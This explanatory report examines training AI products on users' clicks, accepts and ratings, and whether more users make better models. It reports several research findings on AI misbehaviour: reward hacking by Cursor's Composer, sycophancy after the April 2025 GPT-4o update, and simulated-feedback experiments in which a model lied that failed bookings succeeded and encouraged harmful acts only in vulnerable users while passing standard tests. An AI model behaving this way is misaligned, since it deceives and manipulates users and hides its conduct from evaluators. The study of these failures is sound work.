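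Jiang and colleagues started from old ads that advertisers had run with several different texts. The image, title and target audience were the same for each version, so differences in clicks came mostly from the wording. They paired the texts and labeled the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used its scores to train the model that writes the ads. They had to add a length penalty because that model tended to write ads that were too long.

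For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama had started as the imitation model and was then trained on clicks, so the comparison isolates the effect of that extra training. By Meta's own figures, the average click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The p-value was 0.03, and the published standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.7% to 13%, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 6.7%.

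Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, although they made about the same number of ads. This is useful evidence because Jiang and colleagues hadn't trained the model to make advertisers choose its suggestions. But having more versions also gives Meta's system a better chance of finding one that works, so part of the increase in clicks may come from more versions rather than better text.

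Clicks don't measure what advertisers or the people who see their ads ultimately want. Advertisers mostly want sales, and Jiang and colleagues say they used clicks only because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. If the new wording attracts people who are less interested in buying, and the share of clickers who buy falls by more than about 6%, the advertiser makes fewer sales despite the extra clicks. The people who see the ads want to find something they need, or to be left alone. They may click because an ad misled them, and training would still reward that click.

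The experiment shows that training on clicks can produce more clicks on a real product at scale. Jiang and colleagues trained on past ads in a single round and never used the results of AdLlama's own ads, so the experiment doesn't test continuous live training. They also didn't compare clicks with labelers' judgments of the same texts.

### Does live feedback reduce reward hacking?

Kuaishou and Cursor disagree about whether training on live use reduces the risk of reward hacking. Kuaishou's OneRec Team argues that users' actions reflect their real preferences, so training on them avoids the errors that a policy can exploit in a reward model. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor think the risk is greater in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they also think reward hacking is more likely to be caught there,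 because real users notice when their work isn't getting done.

The OneRec Team is right that removing the reward model removes its errors. In a small example of the problem, AdLlama's training pushed it toward text that was too long, so Meta used a length penalty. But live rewards can also be hacked. If Kuaishou had rewarded raw watch time, the model could have scored higher by recommending longer videos, so the team compares each viewing with viewings of videos of similar length. The team doesn't report a test that counts hacks with a reward model and with live rewards, so its claim rests on the argument alone.

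Cursor's first claim has better support, because Composer exploited two flaws in the live system. Its second claim is less certain. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. This is true, but it leaves open whether the reward does capture what users want. Cursor's own monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints from users. A single question looks reasonable to the person who receives it, and the problem shows up only across many sessions.

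Reward hacking also happens in simulated training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the company warned that this made reward hacking more likely. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Live training would not reward tricks that only work in a fake environment, which supports Cursor's view that it makes some kinds of cheating harder.

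Live feedback seems to replace some hacks with others. It should work best against hacks that quickly annoy people, such as a tool that does nothing when asked to fix a bug. It offers much less protection against hacks that users like or can't detect, such as code that runs today and fails next month. Users may also have less information to judge by as tasks get longer. At the time of the report, Composer's users usually responded within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work for hours between responses. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. But users who get back several hours of work may also check less of it.

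### Measuring something the company didn't train on

In most of these cases, the main evidence of improvement is the signal the company trained on, or something close to it. A rise in that signal shows that training worked as intended, but to show that the product got better, a company needs a measure that was not used in the reward.

| Product | What the company trained on | Main gain, by its own figures | A more independent measure |
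|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Accept rate up 28% | Time to finish a task, including later repairs |
| Composer | Users' responses to its work | Lasting edits up 2.28% | Bugs found later, and blind reviews of the code |
| OneRec-V2 | Relative watch time and dislikes | Time in app up 0.467% and 0.741% | Whether people are glad the next day that they watched |
| AdLlama | Clicks on ads | Click-through rate up 6.7% | Purchases that buyers don't return |

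For coding tools, a company could settle much of the question with a three-way experiment. It would keep one copy of a model unchanged, train a second on users' actions, and train a third on labelers' judgments at the same total cost. It would then randomly assign programmers to one of the three copies for several months, by whole teams because teammates edit each other's code. The main outcome would be the share of the model's code that someone has to repair or remove within 90 days. Experienced programmers would also review samples of code without knowing which copy had helped write it, since a team could make fewer repairs because it looked less carefully for bugs.

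If the copy trained on users' actions had a higher accept rate but its code needed just as many repairs as the unchanged copy's, the training would mainly have taught it to make suggestions that people accept. If its code needed fewer repairs than the unchanged copy's but no fewer than the labeler-trained copy's, users' actions would be useful but no better than paid judgments. Fan's argument for learning from users would get strong support only if the user-trained copy's code needed fewer repairs than the code from either of the other copies.

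A large company could collect enough edits to detect a small improvement. Suppose 5% of edits need repairs and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4.75%. If every edit were independent, it would need about 120,000 edits in each group. Edits from the same team aren't independent, so the real number would be several times higher. But Cursor Tab alone handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. The company would also have to keep the repair rate out of the reward. Otherwise the model could learn to write code that people are reluctant to touch, and the repair rate would fall without the code getting any better.

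## What happens when users reward agreement and flattery?

If enough users reward agreement, a model trained on their feedback will learn sycophancy. Someone who asks a chat assistant whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister would enjoy hearing yes, and can give a thumbs-up within seconds. They can't easily check the answer, whereas code that a programmer should have rejected may later fail a test.

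### How people rate an AI that takes their side

For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged that the poster was in the wrong. On average, 11 leading chat models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

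They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had background instructions to treat the person's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

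In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report detailed ratings for the live chat and one of the reading experiments. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the AI took the person's side.

| Measure | Reading a reply (804 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
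| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants therefore gave better ratings to the AI that made them less willing to apologize. They also called the agreeing AI and the critical one "objective" and "fair" about equally often, so a developer can't count on users to notice flattery and rate it lower.

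But the comparison was with an AI that told people they had behaved badly, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o: one that agreed with them, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who treated these choices as evidence of better advice would be mistaken.

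### Chatbots selected for engagement

Chai runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to train on such conversations. The researchers trained small reward models to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply, or whether the user would ask for a different one. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

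This selection never changed the chatbot itself, which limited how far it could drift. A flattering reply could win only if the original chatbot had already written it as one of the four. In a 30-day A/B test, the company compared three reward models with the same chatbot without any selection. By Chai's own figures:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
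|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the first two probably reflect a real difference. Selecting for longer conversations lengthened them most but brought back the fewest extra users. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' model of engagement, in which people can spend longer on something without valuing it more.

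A request for another reply usually means the user has noticed a fault, and avoiding those faults seems to have mattered more. Chai's star ratings also support this. Users gave 84% of rated replies the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to recognize four-star replies barely changed conversation length. Reward models trained to avoid replies with one star, or with either one or two stars, lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%.

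Irvine and colleagues didn't measure flattery or whether the people who came back were better off. Return visits may reflect most of what users want from an entertainment app, but they are a poor test of an assistant that people consult about their health or marriage.

### Meta's Love reactions

Meta's experiment relied on heart emojis, which it calls Love reactions. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, add them to only about 0.1% of messages.

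Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link to retention. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active one to two weeks later, controlling for how much they used the assistant that day. A rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. People who already like the assistant may give more hearts and return more often, so the comparison doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return.

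The team trained a reward model on a million examples, each containing an answer, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a record of whether the user had added a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, because a random sample of a million would have contained only about 1,000 of them. When they gave the reward model one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the answer with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

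Meta also checked whether the reward model could predict how a new version of the assistant would do. For ten versions, it compared the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, which makes the reward model useful for screening versions before release. But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions to raise this score. Such training can make the score a poor predictor, because the assistant can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

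Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both trained on labelers' judgments. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
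| Change in Love reactions (live) | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Out of a million answers, the number with hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other, gains of about 10% and 28%. The 95% range for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have given several hearts. The reward model had predicted gains of 18% and 33%, both within the margins of error, so it still predicted fairly well after training.

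These gains are also too small to be much evidence about retention. If the first-day ratio counts hearts per message, a 28% gain is a rise of only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, the relation Meta found would then predict an increase of about 0.02% in the odds of returning. The published live results cover hearts and the assistant's style but include no figures for retention, complaints or accuracy.

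Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero. If we put the score gaps into the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers would prefer the baseline's answers to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The moderate version therefore reduced helpfulness only slightly, but it was also somewhat less safe, with violations on prompts designed to provoke them rising by 1.4 percentage points.

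The safety problem arises partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes scored valid refusals too low. Filtering the training data helped only slightly. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye for no reason. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. After training, the assistant used phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the assistant said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta's reward model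 favored replies that ended the conversation, unlike Chai's first reward model, which favored replies that kept people talking.

The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If they had earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would have added only about 2 of those 28 points. Most of the rest may come from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

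A cheerful tone may be fairly harmless. In one of Cheng and colleagues' reading experiments, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to apologize, but taking people's side had a large effect on both. Meta's test would be more worrying if it had also found that the assistant agreed with users more, but Han and colleagues don't report a measure of that.

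### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's background instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

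OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT remembers about a user). Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

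This is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much each change contributed. The episode is evidence that a thumbs reward can help make a model sycophantic, but not that it would have done so without the other changes.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results than to the testers' unease and released the update.

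OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. OpenAI had trained the updated model to earn better thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the tests provided little independent evidence. Only the testers had noticed a problem, though they hadn't identified it as sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. In its first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also planned to refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy, but it didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Experts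 told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and a full solution would need larger changes in how companies develop and train models.

Users are often right, so counting how often a model agrees with them isn't enough to measure sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift, which labels each user's claim by how valid it is, how much is at stake and how open the question is. The grader can then separate justified agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

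### Combining user signals with other rewards

Changes that are harmless alone can cause sycophancy together. Suppose a user makes a false claim and the model can either correct it or agree. The primary reward gives the correction 1.0 and the agreement 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives the correction 0.2 and the agreement 0.9. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but suppose they are 0.7 for the primary reward and 0.3 for the thumbs reward.

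| | Correction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward alone | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Primary reward 0.7, thumbs 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Same weights, after another change raises the primary reward for agreement to 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Adding thumbs feedback alone doesn't change which answer wins. Neither does the other change alone, since the correction would still lead by 1.0 to 0.8 on the primary reward. With both changes, the answer that agrees with the user wins. A company that tests each change separately could therefore approve both and release a sycophantic model.

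A small weight on user feedback therefore has the most effect when the primary reward gives two answers similar scores. That is useful if the answers differ only in style, but a problem if one of them is false and the primary reward doesn't penalize the error.

Meta trained each reward on its own set of prompts, so in an ordinary chat the reward for hearts could favor a pointless goodbye without the helpfulness reward directly counting against it. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, in which hearts would count only if the answer also has a high helpfulness score. In the example, if an answer had to score at least 0.9 on the primary reward before thumbs counted, agreement would lose no matter how much weight thumbs had. The rule would probably stop most of the goodbyes, but it offers less protection against flattery that also scores high on helpfulness.

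### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model that has information about its users can flatter only those who reward flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used the training method KTO to repeatedly train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

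Researchers trained an assistant on user feedback in four kinds of conversation where they expected it to learn harmful behavior. In one, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users described urges to take drugs, steal or become violent, and they rewarded encouragement, so the assistant learned to give it. Such behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

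In those runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful behavior, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore repeated that test with only 2% of users rewarding it. A short description of each user implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

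This happens because a model that can tell the two groups apart earns the most reward by treating them differently. The result is also hard to detect. In a random sample of 100 conversations, we would expect only two to involve vulnerable users, and a standard test that includes no details about the user may not trigger the behavior. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original.

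The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved scores on the public tests but did little to reduce harmful behavior in the conversations about personal problems, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings but led it to discourage users from making them, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

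The experiments show that training can lead a model to act on the incentive to influence users that Carroll and colleagues had described in theory. They don't show how often this would happen in a real product, because Williams and colleagues chose the situations and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They also acknowledge that one of the four setups was unrealistic. The effect isn't limited to one small model, since larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior. The most important unknowns are how many real users reward answers that harm them, and how easily a model can recognize those users from their conversations. A memory feature would make them easier to recognize.

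### Would labelers do better?

Labelers also like replies that agree with the user. In Cheng and colleagues' reading experiments, paid participants judged replies to a conflict they had no part in. On average, they rated the agreeing reply 9% higher in quality, the same margin as among people discussing their own conflicts. The paid participants were imagining themselves as the user, which an ordinary labeler might not do, but the result suggests that a company can't remove the bias just by having people with no personal stake judge the replies.

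Models can also learn to fool labelers. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which models trained with standard RLHF learned to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. But a model usually knows nothing about the individual labeler who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on labelers in general. A model trained on feedback from users can also learn which tricks work on which users.

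A company can give labelers time, reference material and instructions not to reward flattery. These measures don't stop a user who wants comfort after a fight from rewarding it. So labelers are probably better than users at judging whether an answer was true or too flattering, as long as someone has told them to check.

Users are still good at finding other faults. OpenAI described its thumbs data as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta found that thumbs-downs were associated with lower retention, and Chai gained more from avoiding bad replies than from seeking the highest ratings. These results support using complaints differently from praise. A thumbs-down may point to a broken link or a misread question, but a thumbs-up for taking someone's side in a quarrel is little evidence that the advice was good.

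Training on complaints can also penalize honest answers, as the booking experiment showed. A developer could avoid this by sending disliked answers to labelers and training against an answer only if the labelers find a fault in it. The signal would be slower and more expensive to collect, but users would already have done the hardest part, finding a few bad answers among millions.

### Asking users weeks later

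A rating records how an answer felt at the time, so settling the dispute requires evidence about what happened afterward. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

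People consistently rated the agreeing chatbot more helpful than the other two, and they felt better after talking to it. A developer looking only at those ratings would have chosen it at any point in the three weeks. But its users ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who had the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask close friends and family.

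The harm was small and did not appear on every measure. Agreement did not significantly change how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or their intellectual humility. The three chatbots also had similar effects on emotional well-being. Lower social satisfaction was one of several exploratory outcomes, so that finding needs replication. The study tested a chatbot that researchers had instructed to agree, so it can't show how much sycophancy a given weight on thumbs or hearts would produce.

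A company could test that by training copies of one model with different weights on user feedback, including zero, and randomly assigning users to them. A few weeks later, it would ask a random sample of users whether they had acted on one specific answer, what had happened, and whether they would still want the same advice. The sample should include people who had stopped using the product. For factual questions, experts who didn't know which copy had written an answer would check whether it was true.

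Suppose 10% of people regret following advice from the copy of the model trained without user feedback. The company would need about 15,000 responses for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a company with that many users could collect enough responses even if only a small share of the people it asked replied.

If a moderate weight earned more thumbs-up without increasing regret or errors, that would be good evidence for using it. If thumbs-up and regret rose together, the company would learn how far users' immediate reactions had misled it. Measuring regret can miss some harm, though, because a person who believes a flattering answer may never find out that it was wrong. Someone who stopped speaking to their sister on an assistant's advice may also report three weeks later that it went well, while the sister may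 disagree, so in conflicts the company could ask some users for permission to contact the other person as well.

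## Do more users make a better model?

In the post that Willison quoted, Jim Fan wrote, "The more users you have, the better RLHF you can do", and he expected the better model to attract more users. This loop works only if extra users supply useful data, the data improve the model, and people choose the product because of the improvement.

Even if the loop exists, it can be weak. Suppose 100,000 new users improve a model enough to attract another 20,000, who in turn attract 4,000, and so on. The total comes to 125,000, so the loop adds a quarter to the original gain and then stops. Growth continues indefinitely only if each group of new users brings in a group at least as large.

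### From users to data

A company's user count is a poor guide to how much data it has. In early 2023, Midjourney users upscaled an image for a quarter of their prompts, while users of Meta AI put hearts on about 0.1% of messages. A company also needs more data if it wants to detect smaller differences.

Suppose users accept 30.0% of a coding tool's suggestions, and the developer wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 30.3%. The usual formula for the number of cases needed per version is

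n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good (5% significance), and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The sum is then

n = 2.80² × (0.2100 + 0.2112) / 0.003² = 7.84 × 0.4212 / 0.000009 ≈ 367,000.

The developer needs about 370,000 cases per version, and more in practice, because suggestions shown to the same programmer aren't independent. A tool that shows 20,000 suggestions a day would take 37 days to collect enough for both versions. Cursor Tab, with over 400 million requests a day, could do it in half an hour even if only one request in ten produced a suggestion. For a rare signal like Meta's hearts, detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.11% would take more than 1.6 million answers per version.

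Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many cases. Detecting a 3-point gain in the acceptance rate takes about 3,800 cases per version, while detecting a 0.03-point gain takes about 37 million.

Bias doesn't shrink at all. Suppose version A is really better, and users approve of 1 percentage point more of its suggestions. But version B shows its suggestions at moments when people tend to accept them by accident, which adds 2 points to its acceptance rate. On average B will then appear to lead by 1 point. With acceptance rates near 30%, the developer's chance of choosing the wrong version grows with the amount of data:

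| Cases per version | Chance that the worse version comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 94% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% |

A small company would sometimes pick the better version by luck, while a large one almost never would. Fixing this takes a better measurement, such as a survey of randomly chosen users, which a small company can also afford.

### What a large user base does buy

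Scale helps most with rare prompts. If one request in a million asks for a medieval map of an invented island, a service with a million prompts a day gets about one such request a day, while a service with a hundred million gets about a hundred. The smaller service may need months to learn that the coastlines on its maps look wrong.

A large company can also update its model more often. If Cursor Tab spends most of its two-hour training cycle collecting data, a tool with a hundredth of its traffic would need about a week to collect a batch of the same size.

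Small gains are worth detecting because they add up. Ten successive improvements of 1% each would raise an acceptance rate from 30% to about 33%. A company that can't tell a 1% improvement from chance will miss some of these gains and adopt some changes that do harm. But the ability to detect small gains comes from testing versions on many people, and a company would have it even if it trained its model entirely on labelers' judgments.

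### How much clicks improve a search engine

Researchers have studied the loop longest in web search, where engines learn from which results people click. Economists at Google have argued that the returns to more data diminish quickly, but Microsoft has told regulators that the need for data keeps competitors out.

Users click more often on the results of common queries than of rare ones. This seems to support Microsoft, but common queries may simply be easier. For example, almost everyone who types the name of a website wants the same page. To account for this, *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) followed about 18,000 nearly new queries in the logs of two large search engines. Each query had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the whole year.

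The share of searches that led to a click rose by about 2 percentage points over roughly the first 1,000 clicks, from starting points of 67% on one engine and 71% on the other. New web pages can't explain the rise, because about 98% of clicks went to pages that were already available. The improvement was fastest at the start and appeared to slow after 1,000 clicks.

In a hypothetical example from He and colleagues, a new engine could reach 60% with no click history, while established engines reach 70%. A gain of 2 to 3 points, though small in absolute terms, would then be 20% to 30% of the range in which they compete. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which had an interest in showing that scale matters, but their estimate is modest.

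The researchers also found that scale helps indirectly with rare queries. People who type different queries but click the same pages probably want the same thing, so the engine can combine their data. Grouping 1.1 billion rare queries this way left about a tenth as many distinct requests. A large engine has more examples of each rare query, and its additional clicks also reveal more connections between queries, so it can use more data from related ones.

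Unlike the work above, *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of data while holding everything else fixed. It used Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz ran 5,000 queries through the same algorithm with different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. People then rated the results for about 500 of the queries, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing where any of them came from.

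For popular queries, Cliqz's search results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and by then they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, the results were still improving when it used all its data, but they remained clearly worse than Google's. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so they account for most of the overall gap in quality.

This is good evidence that a small engine needs more data, but "rare" here means rare among Cliqz's users. The experiment counted queries over one week, and people had typed the rarest ones about once. Google may see one of these queries hundreds of times a week and have little more to learn about it. The experiment also can't show whether Google's data would have closed the gap, since Google's algorithm may be better at handling rare queries.

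*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing, a much larger engine. The share of people who clicked the top result rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches for the term, so going from 1,000 searches to 2,000 helps about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. The paper estimates that the first 5,000 searches for a term add 6.1 percentage points to the click rate, while going from 300 to 1,900 adds 1.5.

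The researchers predict that Bing's average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had all of Google's data. They call this prediction more speculative than the rest of their work because it applies what they learned from new queries to established ones. Still, it fits the Cliqz experiment fairly well, since Bing is short of data on a smaller share of its traffic than Cliqz, which was short of data on most of it.

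Nobody has measured comparable curves for image generators or chat assistants. A generative model can apply what it learns about one prompt to many others, so it may need fewer examples of each. The benefit of additional user data would then shrink sooner, which would help a new competitor catch up.

### Do people move to the better product?

Allcott and colleagues also ran an experiment on whether better results attract users. They recruited 2,354 American desktop computer users and tracked their searches through a browser extension. They paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results, putting the best ones last.

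People rated Bing's quality lower, but the reversal reduced its market share by only 3.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A fall of up to 9 points would also fit the data. In its 2024 ruling against Google, a federal court cited the company's own experiments, which similarly suggested that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

Trying the product mattered more. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. Of those paid $10 to switch for two weeks, 33% stayed with Bing once they were free to choose. Many people had apparently underestimated Bing.

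The researchers then simulated the whole loop, in which a larger share brings more data, better results and more users. Giving Bing Google's data left Google's share of the US desktop market at 88.9%, the same as without sharing. Removing misperceptions, inattention and the effort of switching raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. So in search, the loop seems to add very little at the current size of the two leading companies. (Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.)

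Quality may matter more for image generators than for search engines, because people pay for image generators and can see a badly drawn hand immediately. Search engines are free, and most people use whichever one their browser came with. But even paying users have to learn that a rival has improved before they switch to it.

### What the Google case may reveal

A court has ordered something close to the data sharing in that simulation. In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized online search through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. The remedy decision followed in September 2025 and the final judgment in December (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). Google must give qualified competitors data on what people search for, how it ranks the results and what users do with them. It must also share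 its index of websites and license its search results. The order treats users' clicks as data that competitors need and can't easily produce themselves.

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but in late May Google still didn't have to share any data because nobody had settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google asked Mehta to pause the data-sharing order during its appeal. He refused for the time being because any sharing was still months away, Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports. The government has to give the court 45 days' notice before sharing begins, and Google can then ask again.

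*Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 30 October, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were taking too long. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026). Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling, or at least to keep generative AI companies from getting the data.

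The European Union has ordered Google to share more. A July 2026 decision specifies which query, click, view and ranking data Google must provide, including to AI services with a search function, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google has appealed that decision too. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that competitors would get daily records for five years. The main dispute was whether Google could remove most unique queries from the data, and the Cliqz experiment suggests why competitors fought for them. Licensing should begin in January 2027, according to *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026).

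The American order provides only one snapshot of search data. If both orders survive, comparing them may show whether competitors need a steady supply of fresh data or whether one large delivery is enough for them to catch up. The comparison will be rough, since the markets and the other remedies differ. But if competitors' search results improve and their market shares don't, that would support Allcott and colleagues' view that data isn't the main obstacle.

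### When customer data protects a leader

Search is only one market, and data could matter more in others. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two companies that improve their products by learning from customers. In any period, the value of company i's product to a customer is

s_i + f_i(N_i).

Here s_i is the value of the product without any customer data, N_i is the number of periods in which the company has served the market, and f_i is the value that learning has added, up to some ceiling. The companies compete on price. Either one can sell below cost for a while to win customers, because those customers' data will make its product more valuable later.

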